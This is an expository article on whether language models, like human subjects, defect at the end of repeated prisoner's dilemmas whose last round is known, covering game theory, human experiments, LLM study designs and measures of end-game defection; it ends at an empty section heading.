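# How language models play repeated social dilemmas when the end is near

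## Why theory expects defection when the last round is known

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if they all do so. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. When the same two players meet for many rounds, each can respond to the other's past moves, and cooperation may start to pay off. But game theorists have long argued that if both players know which round is the last, selfish and far-sighted players should defect in that round and, reasoning backward from it, in every earlier round too. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models (programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive) play such games, partly to find out whether they follow this pattern.

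### A single round

The most common payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in his work on cooperation in the 1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used them with recent models in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. In each cell below, the player's points come first and the partner's second.

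| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection earns more points in both cases, so a player who wants as many points as possible can choose it without guessing what the partner will do. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each. Taking turns exploiting each other would give each player 5 points over two rounds, less than the 6 they would each get by cooperating in both.

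### Ten rounds with a known end

Now suppose the two players play exactly ten rounds, know this from the start, and add up their points. A strategy for this longer game is a plan for what to do after every possible history. Two simple strategies come up often, and neither ever defects first. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move; it scored highest in both of Axelrod's tournaments between computer programs. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects in every round after that.

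Against either of them, a player who cooperates throughout earns 10 × 3 = 30. Defecting only in round 10 earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because the partner has no later round in which to retaliate. Defecting earlier earns less. Against grim trigger, for example, defecting from round 9 on earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. The best reply is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, make the same point about people who play a game of known length against a computer they know follows grim trigger. The reasoning stops there in that case, because a fixed program does not change its plan in anticipation of the last round.

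But a partner who can do the same calculation also plans to defect in round 10. Waiting until round 10 to defect then earns only 9 × 3 + 1 = 28, while defecting from round 9 earns 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30. The partner can work this out too and plan to defect from round 9, which makes it better to start in round 8. The table shows these steps back to round 1, assuming that both players cooperate until one of them starts to defect.

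| Partner's expected first defection | Points from starting in the same round | Points from starting one round earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Never, unless the player defects first | 30 (no defection at all) | 32 (defection in round 10) |
| Round 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Round 9 | 26 | 28 |
| Round 8 | 24 | 26 |
| Round 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Round 1 | 10 | – |

Starting to defect one round earlier gains exactly 2 points in every row. The player takes 5 points instead of 3 in that round and loses nothing to retaliation, because the partner was going to defect from the next round on anyway. The first defection therefore moves toward the start of the game until both players defect from round 1 and earn 10 points each, a third of what steady cooperation would have given them. Economists call this process unraveling.

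Backward induction solves the game from the last round to the first, each time assuming best play in the rounds that follow. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, round 10 is a single dilemma, so both players defect. Neither player can influence round 10 by what they do in round 9, so round 9 is in effect a single dilemma too, and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

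The result holds for both Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. If a Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game involved cooperation, a player who cooperated in the last round where anyone did could defect there instead, gain at least a point, and lose nothing afterwards, since nobody cooperates after that round anyway. So no Nash equilibrium of the game produces any cooperation in actual play. It may still include odd plans for situations that never arise, such as cooperating if the partner cooperates in round 7. To exclude these, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey,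 Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) notes that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with a known end is for both players to always defect.

### What each defection assumes about the partner

It is easy to treat "defect in the last round" and "defect in every round" as one prediction. They rest on very different assumptions.

Pal and colleagues stress that defecting in round 10 is the better move whatever the player believes about its opponent. The player does have to know that the round is the last one and care only about its own points.

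A selfish player has reason to defect in round 9 if it expects its partner to defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, and it need not be certain of this. Suppose the partner is about to cooperate in round 9, and let q be the probability the player assigns to the partner copying its round-9 move in round 10 instead of defecting regardless. Cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 then earns an expected 3 + 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 4 + 4q over the two rounds, while defecting in both earns 5 + 1 = 6. The player should therefore wait until round 10 to defect if q exceeds one half.

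Defecting from round 1 requires many layers of expectations about the partner. To defect in round 8 of a ten-round game, a player must expect the partner to defect in round 9, which means expecting that the partner expects the player to defect in round 10. Each earlier round adds another layer. Theorists usually cover all the layers by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end, though a game of fixed length needs only finitely many of these layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives the example of a three-move game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The first player stops at once if both are rational, each knows that the other is, and the first also knows that the second knows her to be rational.

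Theorists dispute whether common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction result. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (Aumann, 1995) proves that it does for games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. The repeated prisoner's dilemma falls outside that class because its players move simultaneously. The economist Ken Binmore had objected in 1987 that rational players need not stick to their backward-induction strategies once somebody has departed from the predicted path. Suppose a partner has cooperated for seven rounds when the theory predicted defection in all of them. The backward-induction argument requires the player to keep believing that this partner will defect in round 8. The player might reasonably conclude otherwise, and a clever partner might cooperate early to encourage that conclusion.

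Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, also considered games of perfect information, and narrowed the requirement to each player knowing that the others are rational at later decision points, regardless of earlier ones. So the disagreement is mostly about whether past cooperation should count as evidence about future moves. Backward induction works if players dismiss that cooperation as a mistake, but can fail if they learn from it.

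A player who cooperates in round 3 of a ten-round game may be perfectly rational but have doubts about the partner. In round 10, beliefs about the partner no longer matter, because defection earns more points whatever the partner does. A player who still cooperates either has some aim besides its own points or has failed to account for the game ending. An experiment that looks only at the last round therefore tests something much simpler than backward induction.

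### When no round is certain to be the last

The picture is different in an indefinite game, where after each round another one follows with a fixed continuation probability, written δ. The standard calculation pits a player against grim trigger. With the payoffs above, cooperating for as long as the game lasts has an expected value of

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Defecting at once brings 5 points and then 1 in every later round:

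5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and the payoff for mutual defection. Defection gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so the player should cooperate if it expects at least one more round on average. At δ = 0.5, it expects exactly one. Duffy and colleagues derive the same threshold of 0.5 for their payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15.

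By contrast, a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. Against grim trigger, steady cooperation earns an expected 30 points, while immediate defection earns only 14. Because δ never changes, the player faces the same problem in every round, so if cooperating is right at the start, it remains right throughout the game. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium.

When players know the game ends after ten rounds, the chance of another round is 1 after each of the first nine and 0 after the tenth. In round 10, that chance is below the threshold needed for cooperation, so defection is best. Another round is certain to follow round 9, but both players will defect in it anyway, so defecting in round 9 loses no future cooperation.

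Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, because a player gains nothing by cooperating alone. Under a stricter test, grim trigger must do at least as well as always defecting for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use either strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires δ ≥ 0.6.

Many real situations lie between these two cases. An experimenter may fix the number of rounds but not tell the players (a hidden end), and what theory predicts then depends on what the players believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma describes an argument that a commonly known ceiling on the number of rounds is enough to start the induction, even if the ceiling is far beyond any plausible length. Under this argument, both players would defect if they ever reached the ceiling,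 so they would also defect one round earlier, and so on. Continuation probabilities that both players know to shrink toward zero have a similar effect, because the players can compute the round from which the future no longer outweighs an immediate gain. However, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. The induction requires everybody to know that everybody knows the length, and slight uncertainty about what others know can be enough to stop it.

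### A small chance of facing tit-for-tat

Embrey and colleagues found across several experiments that people usually cooperate until late in a game with a known end. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) is the most influential attempt to reconcile this with selfish rationality. It keeps the known end and the selfish players, but makes one player slightly unsure about the other. If the players are Ann and Bob, both are selfish, but Bob thinks there is a small probability, ε, that Ann can only play tit-for-tat.

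1. If it ever becomes common knowledge that Ann is selfish, ordinary backward induction applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect until the end.
2. A tit-for-tat player never defects on a partner who has just cooperated. Ann's first unprovoked defection therefore gives her away. It earns her 5 points once and 1 point in every round after that.
3. Bob can test Ann cheaply by cooperating until she defects and defecting from then on. If she plays tit-for-tat, he gets 3 points in every remaining round. If she is selfish, he ends up at most 1 point below what mutual defection in all the remaining rounds would have given him. That possible loss stays fixed while the possible gain grows with the number of rounds left, so in a long game even a small ε makes the future valuable to Bob.
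4. Ann can secure almost as much as Bob simply by imitating tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player's total never falls more than 5 points behind the partner's.
5. While many rounds remain, Ann thus compares a single gain from defecting with a long stretch of profitable play, and she imitates tit-for-tat. A selfish Ann and a tit-for-tat Ann now behave identically, so Bob learns nothing from her moves. His doubt stays at ε and the same reasoning applies in the next round.
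6. Near the end too few rounds remain for the reputation to be worth protecting, and defection begins.

In every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on ε but not on the length of the game. In a sequential equilibrium, each move is optimal given the player's current beliefs, and players update those beliefs by Bayes' rule where they can.

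The limit can be high, though. Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0, mutual cooperation 1, defecting on a cooperator a, and cooperating with a defector b. They show that Ann is certain to follow tit-for-tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2ε) / ε rounds remain. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 become a = 2 and b = −0.5, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives 62 rounds. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a ten-round game with that much doubt. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose and mention a case in which the calculation allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although one should expect it only in the very last. The model explains why selfish players might cooperate until late, but it does not predict the round in which cooperation should break down in a short game. Kreps and colleagues describe the play near the end as very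 complex and do not work it out in full.

Cooperation can arise even when Bob knows that Ann is selfish, as long as Ann is not sure that he knows. She will imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he will play along because he gets a higher payoff by seeming to be fooled than by revealing what he knows. The qualitative result is the same if Ann knows that Bob knows, but Bob is not sure that she does.

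The kind of doubt matters. In a second version of the model, each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one of several possible equilibria, but if only one player is under suspicion, both defect throughout. Later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, showed that suitably chosen doubts can support any level of cooperation. That makes the approach hard to refute from behaviour without also knowing what the players believe.

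Other assumptions can also produce late cooperation among nearly selfish players. One is that players ignore small differences in their totals. Each step of the unraveling above gains a player 2 points on a total of about 30, so a player who treats 28 and 30 as the same has no reason to take it. Another is that players have limited ability to compute. Cooperating until a particular late round and then defecting requires keeping count of the rounds, which a player with too little memory cannot do.

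### How a language model plays a round

In the experiments with language models, a computer program runs the match. Before each round, it sends the model a prompt containing the rules, a record of earlier play and a question. The model answers with a move. The program looks up the points, adds the result to the record and sends the next prompt. When two models play each other, the program collects both answers before either model receives the other's move.

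The prompt in Pal and colleagues' main experiment is typical. It describes an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds, calls the two moves L and R to avoid the words cooperate and defect, and lists the points for each combination. It also includes the result of the previous round and explains that the final reward is the total over all rounds. The model must reply with a single character, L or R, and no explanation. For their ten-round games, they supplied the whole history each round. They told the models in one version that there would be exactly ten rounds, and in the other that there would be at least ten.

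The prompt is thus the model's only source of information about when the game ends. To defect in the last round for the reason the theory gives, a model has to compare the stated length of the game with the number of rounds already recorded, and choose its move to maximize its own points. A one-character reply shows which move the model made, but not whether this calculation produced it.

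## How people behave near a known end

People rarely play the repeated prisoner's dilemma the way backward induction prescribes. In games of eight or ten rounds, most experienced players cooperate at first and defect in the last few rounds. As they play more such games against new partners, the first defection tends to move earlier, but it moves slowly and did not reach round 1 in games of that length in any of the experiments below. In the final round, experienced players mostly defect, as the theory predicts.

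### The usual course of a ten-round game

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 supergames each. A supergame is one complete repeated game, here ten rounds against the same anonymous opponent. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs per round and mutual defection paid 10. A player who defected on a cooperator gained 145, and the cooperator lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their moves by intercom, and wrote down a reason for each one.

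Selten and Stoecker counted supergames in which both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds, then one or both defected, and both defected in every round after that. They also included supergames in which both cooperated to the end. Only 18% of the first five supergames fit this pattern, but 96% of the last five did. So the students first had to learn to cooperate, and only later discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. Selten and Stoecker argue that this order is evidence against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, which predicts this pattern from the first supergame.

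Students then began planning to defect earlier. The average round in which they intended to defect first fell from 9.2 in the 13th supergame to 7.4 in the 25th, with 11 standing for no intention to defect. The figures are for intentions because a player's plan can't be observed when the opponent defects first. That happened in 198 of 621 cases, for which Selten and Stoecker relied on the students' written reasons or made an estimate. The average fell in all six groups of players, but by very different amounts. In the last supergame, it was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another.

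### Unraveling through experience

Selten and Stoecker explain the gradual shift toward earlier defection with a simple learning rule. The shift resembles backward induction, but the rule does not require the students to reason backward from the end. A player whose opponent defected first plans, with some probability, to defect one round earlier next time. A player who defected in the same round as the opponent may also plan to defect one round earlier. A player who defected first may wait one round longer next time, because the opponent might have gone on cooperating. In the data, only 21 of 585 reactions went in a direction that the rule excludes.

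They also estimated the probabilities for each student from the first 20 supergames, simulated the last five, and ranked the students in each group by how far their plans shifted in the simulations. The correlation between this ranking and the actual one ranged from 0.46 to 0.96 in the five groups they could test, and was statistically significant in three. With six players per group this is modest support, but it suggests that people can unravel cooperation by reacting to their previous game.

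Embrey and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee (2016) in which teams of two discussed their moves before playing. The teams tried to defect one round before they expected their opponents to, without considering that the opponents might be thinking the same. They used a single step of backward induction and repeated it from game to game.

Andreoni and Miller (1993) found that the first defection moved later, not earlier. When 14 people played 20 ten-round supergames, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5. To find out why the results differed, Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from this and four other experiments, with 340 subjects in all, and ran a new experiment.

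They answer that players learn two things at once. One is to follow a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round, or until someone defects sooner, and defect from then on. Beginners often defect early, return to cooperation, and then defect again. In Andreoni and Miller's data, 29% of play in the first supergame was consistent with a threshold strategy, compared with 79% in the last. As the stray early defections disappear, the average first defection moves later, even if nobody has become more willing to cooperate near the end.

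Players also learn to choose an earlier threshold, so that they defect before their partners do. In one of the new eight-round treatments, cooperation between pairs who both cooperated in round 1 broke down about one round earlier for every ten supergames played, even though the overall average first defection stayed at round 5.3.

### How payoffs and length matter

In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 supergames, changing partners between supergames. In every treatment, players earned 51 points each for mutual cooperation and 39 each for mutual defection. In the "easy" version, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 63 points and the cooperator earned 22. In the "difficult" version, those payoffs were 87 and 5. Supergames lasted either four or eight rounds in each version.

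To compare these treatments, Embrey and colleagues ask how likely a player must think it is that the partner plays grim trigger, if the only alternative is a partner who always defects. Suppose we rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Let defecting on a cooperator give 1 + g, and let cooperating with a defector give −ℓ. Over H rounds, a player who uses grim trigger gets H against another grim-trigger player and −ℓ against a defector. Always defecting gets 1 + g and 0. The two are equally good when the probability p of facing grim trigger satisfies

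pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g), or p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

A low value means cooperating at the start is worthwhile even for a player with little trust in the partner. The table gives this value for each treatment, along with cooperation rates in the first 15 supergames and in the later ones.

| Treatment | Required p | Round-1 cooperation, early → late supergames | Final-round cooperation, early → late supergames |
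|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |

The important comparison is between the two middle rows, the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game, which have the same p. Embrey and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them in cooperation at the start. The eight-round game should have produced more if people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason backward through so many rounds, as many researchers have assumed. Embrey and colleagues conclude instead that length matters mainly because it makes cooperation more valuable. However, the late rates differ by 12 points, and with three sessions per treatment the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

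The formula also gives a rough prediction for the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In that game, g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so p is about 0.06. By this measure, the game favours early cooperation far more than any of the four treatments in the table does.

Final-round cooperation is low in every treatment, but it is much higher among beginners than among experienced players. Across the 11 treatments of the earlier experiments, between 10% and 37% of subjects cooperated in the last round of their first supergame. In their last supergame, the rate was 12% or less in nine of the treatments. The other two rates were 23%, in an eight-round game with an unusually small gain from defecting, and 27%, in an experiment where people played only two supergames. A human rate of last-round cooperation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much practice the subjects had.

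Thirty supergames are too few to show where unraveling ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 supergames. In the simulations of the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could still exceed 80% after long experience. In the other three treatments, overall cooperation soon fell below 10%. It also fell below 10%, in fewer than 50 supergames, when they gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs. The difference seems to come more from the payoffs than from the people, although 1,000 supergames is a long extrapolation from 30.

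### A known end compared with a random one

Cooperation might also decline over a game because earlier defections provoke retaliation, whether or not the end is near. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games of known length with randomly ending games of the same expected length, using 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The continuation probability δ was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, so games lasted an average of one, two or four rounds, respectively. In the other sessions, the students knew that each game would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Nobody played more than one game with the same partner.

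| Expected number of rounds | Cooperation with a random end | Cooperation with a known end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

These rates cover all rounds from the fourth supergame of each treatment onward and combine two sets of payoffs. In both sets, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 100 points and the cooperator earned 10. Each player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection in one set, and 75 and 45 in the other.

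At δ = 0.5, cooperation differed between the two sets of payoffs, which the combined rates don't show. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least (100 − 65) / (100 − 35) = 0.54 for the first set and (100 − 75) / (100 − 45) = 0.45 for the second, so 0.5 is just too low for the first and just high enough for the second. Dal Bó's table of outcomes implies cooperation rates of 13%, 17% and 36% at the three values of δ for the first set, and 7%, 32% and 39% for the second. At δ = 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. Cooperation rose roughly where the theory predicts, though many people still defected when cooperation was an equilibrium.

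The effect of the end shows most clearly round by round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random end, δ = 0.75 | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Known end after round 4 | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

Cooperation in the known last round was 11%, almost the same as the 10% in single-round games. In round 4 of the random-end games, where players had been together just as long but might still meet again, 35% cooperated. The known end may not explain the whole difference, because players in the known-end games had also suffered more defections by then and had more reason to distrust their partners. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments, by Reuben and Suetens (2012) and by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), designed to separate the effect of this distrust from the effect of having no future rounds. Both found that people cooperated mainly for strategic reasons.

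Dal Bó suggests that people have to learn about known ends because they rarely meet them outside the laboratory. His data fit this. In the four-round games, cooperation fell from 32% in the first supergame to 21% in the tenth, while in the random-end games with δ = 0.75 it rose from 40% to 46%.

### Guessing when a random game will end

Some people try to defect just before the end even when they cannot know when it will come, which Duffy and colleagues call end-timing. The researchers had people play games with a random end against a computer, and told them exactly how its grim-trigger strategy worked. A player who was right to cooperate in round 1 had no reason to stop later, yet a substantial minority cooperated for some rounds and then defected, apparently in the round they guessed would be the last.

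Defecting is usually not worthwhile with these payoffs, because it gains 45 points at once but loses 45 in every later round. At a continuation probability of δ = 0.7, a player can expect 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 further rounds, so the expected later loss is 105 points. The players may have believed that a game becomes more likely to stop the longer it has lasted.

Players knew the computer's strategy, so fear that their partner was about to defect cannot explain their late defection. Confusion could explain some of it. Between 40% and 54% of players in the three samples cooperated at least once after their own defection had already triggered permanent retaliation, which can only lose points. But that mistake became rarer with experience, while timing defection to the end became more common. There were also signs that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection timed their defection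 this way more often. Late defection therefore does not by itself show that a player knew when the game would end.

### Players who never defect first

Three of Selten and Stoecker's 35 students, on principle, never planned to defect first. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) found a much larger group of such players in a much longer experiment, reported in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The 94 participants, recruited online, played up to 400 ten-round supergames over twenty consecutive weekdays. For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier in the supergame, as in the shorter experiments, but its timing stopped changing after about a week.

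Around 40% of the players, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, kept cooperating for as long as their partners did, even though the other players regularly exploited them. In a summary on the blog Decision Science News, the researchers report that the players together earned 84% of the highest possible total. The researchers also ran simulations, in which cooperation unraveled when the population had too few resilient cooperators.

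Embrey and colleagues found a weaker effect when they removed the most cooperative subjects from their own simulations. These subjects slowed unraveling only to a limited extent. The two findings may be compatible if the effect depends on the size of the cooperative minority. A partner who cooperates to the end makes it profitable for others to delay defecting, but a player who rarely meets such a partner has little reason to delay. People willing to play the same game for four weeks may also differ from students who come to a laboratory once or twice.

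Resilient cooperators are easy to overlook in final-round averages. If they make up 40% of a population and partners are random, only 16% of pairs contain two of them. If everyone else defects before the last round, only about 16% of players cooperate in that round, although 40% would have done so with a partner who was still cooperating.

### Larger groups

Economists study the same conflict in larger groups with the public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. If there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pot, a player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Yet the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. With two players who can contribute either everything or nothing, the game is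 a prisoner's dilemma in which g equals ℓ.

In repeated public goods games, people typically contribute a substantial part of their money at first, and average contributions then fall over the rounds. Because the decline is usually gradual, it is weaker evidence of a reaction to the end than a sudden drop in the last round would be. People may be responding to others who give less, or working out that keeping the money pays more. Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), cited by Embrey and colleagues, compared how people played this game with other people and with computers. They concluded that much of the cooperation usually credited to concern for others came from players misunderstanding how to maximize their income.

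## How the experiments are built and how end-game defection is measured

When a language model defects in the tenth of ten rounds, it may be reacting to the end of the game, retaliating against its opponent, or just defecting at its usual rate. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they choose the prompt and the opponent for that purpose.

### What the model knows about the end

A prompt can contain five kinds of information about the length of the game. In the table below, a player that cares only about its own points has just reached round 10.

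| Information in the prompt | What the player knows in round 10 | Best move |
|---|---|---|
| An exact number ("ten rounds") | This round is the last | Defect |
| "At least ten rounds" | More rounds may follow, with unknown probability | Depends on the player's beliefs |
| A continuation probability, δ | Another round follows with probability δ | Cooperating can be best if δ is high enough |
| Only the current round number | Nine rounds have passed | Depends on the player's beliefs |
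| Nothing | Only what the record of play reveals | Depends on the player's beliefs |

The most direct test is to tell the models exactly how many rounds they will play. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) did this with 25 models. The prompt also gave the current round, so the models did not have to keep count.

Pal and colleagues compared games in which the model is told there will be "exactly ten" rounds with games in which it is told there will be "at least ten". In both versions, the model knows in rounds 1 to 9 that another round will follow. The versions differ only in what can happen after round 10, so if play was similar until then, a difference in round 10 is hard to explain by anything other than the known end. However, a model may take "at least ten" as a hint that the game will stop at ten, which would weaken the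 comparison.

When the chance of the game ending after each round is stated, the experimenter can calculate what theory predicts. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses much the same design as Dal Bó's experiment with people, with random and fixed endings matched for expected length. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the stated chance of ending was 10%, 25% or 75%, which gives average lengths of 10, 4 and 1.3 rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish player would have no reason to cooperate in the 75% condition. Random endings also leave less data on later rounds. With a 10% chance of ending (δ = 0.9), only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of games reach round 10, or about 12 of every 30 matches.

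If the prompt doesn't say when the game ends, the model has to guess. At "round 10", it might expect the game to stop because ten is a common length. Other parts of the prompt can also affect the guess. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) told models to get as many points as possible "in the long run", which suggests that the game will last many rounds.

### The opponent

Many experiments use self-play, in which copies of the same model play each other. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) uses only self-play. In self-play, a known end affects both players at once. If one copy starts to defect in round 8, the other's defection in round 9 may be a reaction to that rather than to the approaching end. The same problem arises when two different models play each other, or when a model plays a person who has learned to defect a round early.

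A fixed-strategy opponent, a program that follows a set rule, removes this problem because it does not react to the approaching end. It also presents every model with the same behaviour. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses four such programs, which play tit-for-tat, choose at random, always cooperate or always defect. But only tit-for-tat gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Against the other three, defection earns more in every round because the player's choices do not affect the program's later moves.

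The same is true of the random opponents that Fontana and colleagues used, and of the three programs in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), an early study of OpenAI's GPT models. Of those three programs, one always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected once and then cooperated. A model that has not been told its opponent's rule may still cooperate for a while to avoid retaliation. But if it defects from early on, the experiment shows little about how it responds to the end.

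### History, labels and room to reason

A model's behaviour can change late in a game simply because the record of past rounds has grown, even when the end is not near. Fontana and colleagues had Meta's Llama 2 play 100 rounds against a program that always defected. The model was defecting consistently after 5 to 10 rounds. When the prompt contained the whole history, it then began to cooperate again, and it cooperated fully after round 50, although its opponent never had. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved much the same with either amount of history.

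Fontana and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the prompt by asking them about the rules, past moves, current scores and the current round number. Accuracy was 80% to 100% on most questions. Such checks are especially useful in games with a known end, where a model can cooperate in the last round simply because it has miscounted.

Most experimenters avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect", which carry moral associations. Akata and colleagues called the moves F and J. Affonso drew one of six letter pairs at random for each match and varied the order of the two options in the prompt, so that any bias toward a particular letter or position would average out.

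Akata and colleagues allowed only a one-token answer (a token is a word or piece of a word), so the model could not write out a calculation. Affonso let models explain their choices, and some of these were reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Letting models reason may change their behaviour as well as make it easier to interpret. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, coders marked which of the models' written explanations mentioned the time horizon. A mention shows that the model registered the information, though it may not have acted on it.

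### Three measures

Let c(t) be the share of players who cooperate in round t. The simplest measure of end-game defection in a ten-round game is the drop in the last round:

drop = c(9) − c(10)

Affonso uses the same quantity with the opposite sign and calls it the endgame effect. This measure does not capture earlier changes. Cooperation by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 100% in round 1 to 57% in round 10, but its endgame effect was +1.4 points because the decline was over by round 9.

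The conditional final-round rate counts only players who had no fresh reason to retaliate:

conditional rate = (players who cooperate in round 10 after their opponent cooperated in round 9) / (all players whose opponent cooperated in round 9)

This is closer to what we want to know, but it rests on fewer observations. It also doesn't rule out retaliation, since a player may still be punishing a defection from round 5. A stricter version counts only matches in which both players cooperated throughout the first nine rounds. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent did, but combines all rounds, so that figure can't show whether the last round differed from the others.

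The round of first defection captures unraveling:

first defection = the smallest t in which the player defects, or 11 if it never does

The average round of first defection can be misleading. If half the players defect in round 1 and the other half never do, the average is round 6, a round in which nobody changed their behaviour. Also, when the opponent defects first, the measure doesn't show when the player had planned to defect, a problem Selten and Stoecker faced too.

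### An invented example

Suppose Model A copies its opponent's last move regardless of the game's length. It plays ten matches of ten rounds. Three opponents defect from round 5 on, three defect from round 9 on, and four always cooperate. Model A therefore starts to defect in round 6 in three matches and in round 10 in another three.

Model B plays ten matches against tit-for-tat. In three, it defects from round 6 on for reasons unrelated to the match ending. In another three, it defects in round 10 because that round is the last. In the remaining four, it cooperates throughout.

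| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in rounds 1–5 | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperation in rounds 6–9 | 70% | 70% |
| Cooperation in round 10 | 40% | 40% |
| Average round of first defection | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Conditional final-round rate | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Drop from round 9 to 10 with a hidden end | 30 points | 0 points |
| Conditional final-round rate with a hidden end | 4 of 4 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

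The two models have identical cooperation curves, although none of Model A's defections are a response to the approaching end. Their conditional rates differ because that measure excludes the six matches in which Model A was retaliating. The conditional rate does not identify the cause of Model B's three late defections, which could also come from a problem like Llama 2's trouble with long histories.

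To measure how much of a model's decline is due to knowing when the game ends, the experimenter needs to repeat the games with the end hidden. The opponents, payoffs and number of rounds stay the same, and only the information about length in the prompt changes. When the end is hidden, Model A still drops by 30 points, so the known end explains none of its decline. Model B no longer drops, so the known end explains all 30 points of its fall in the last round.

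### A hidden end scored as a known one

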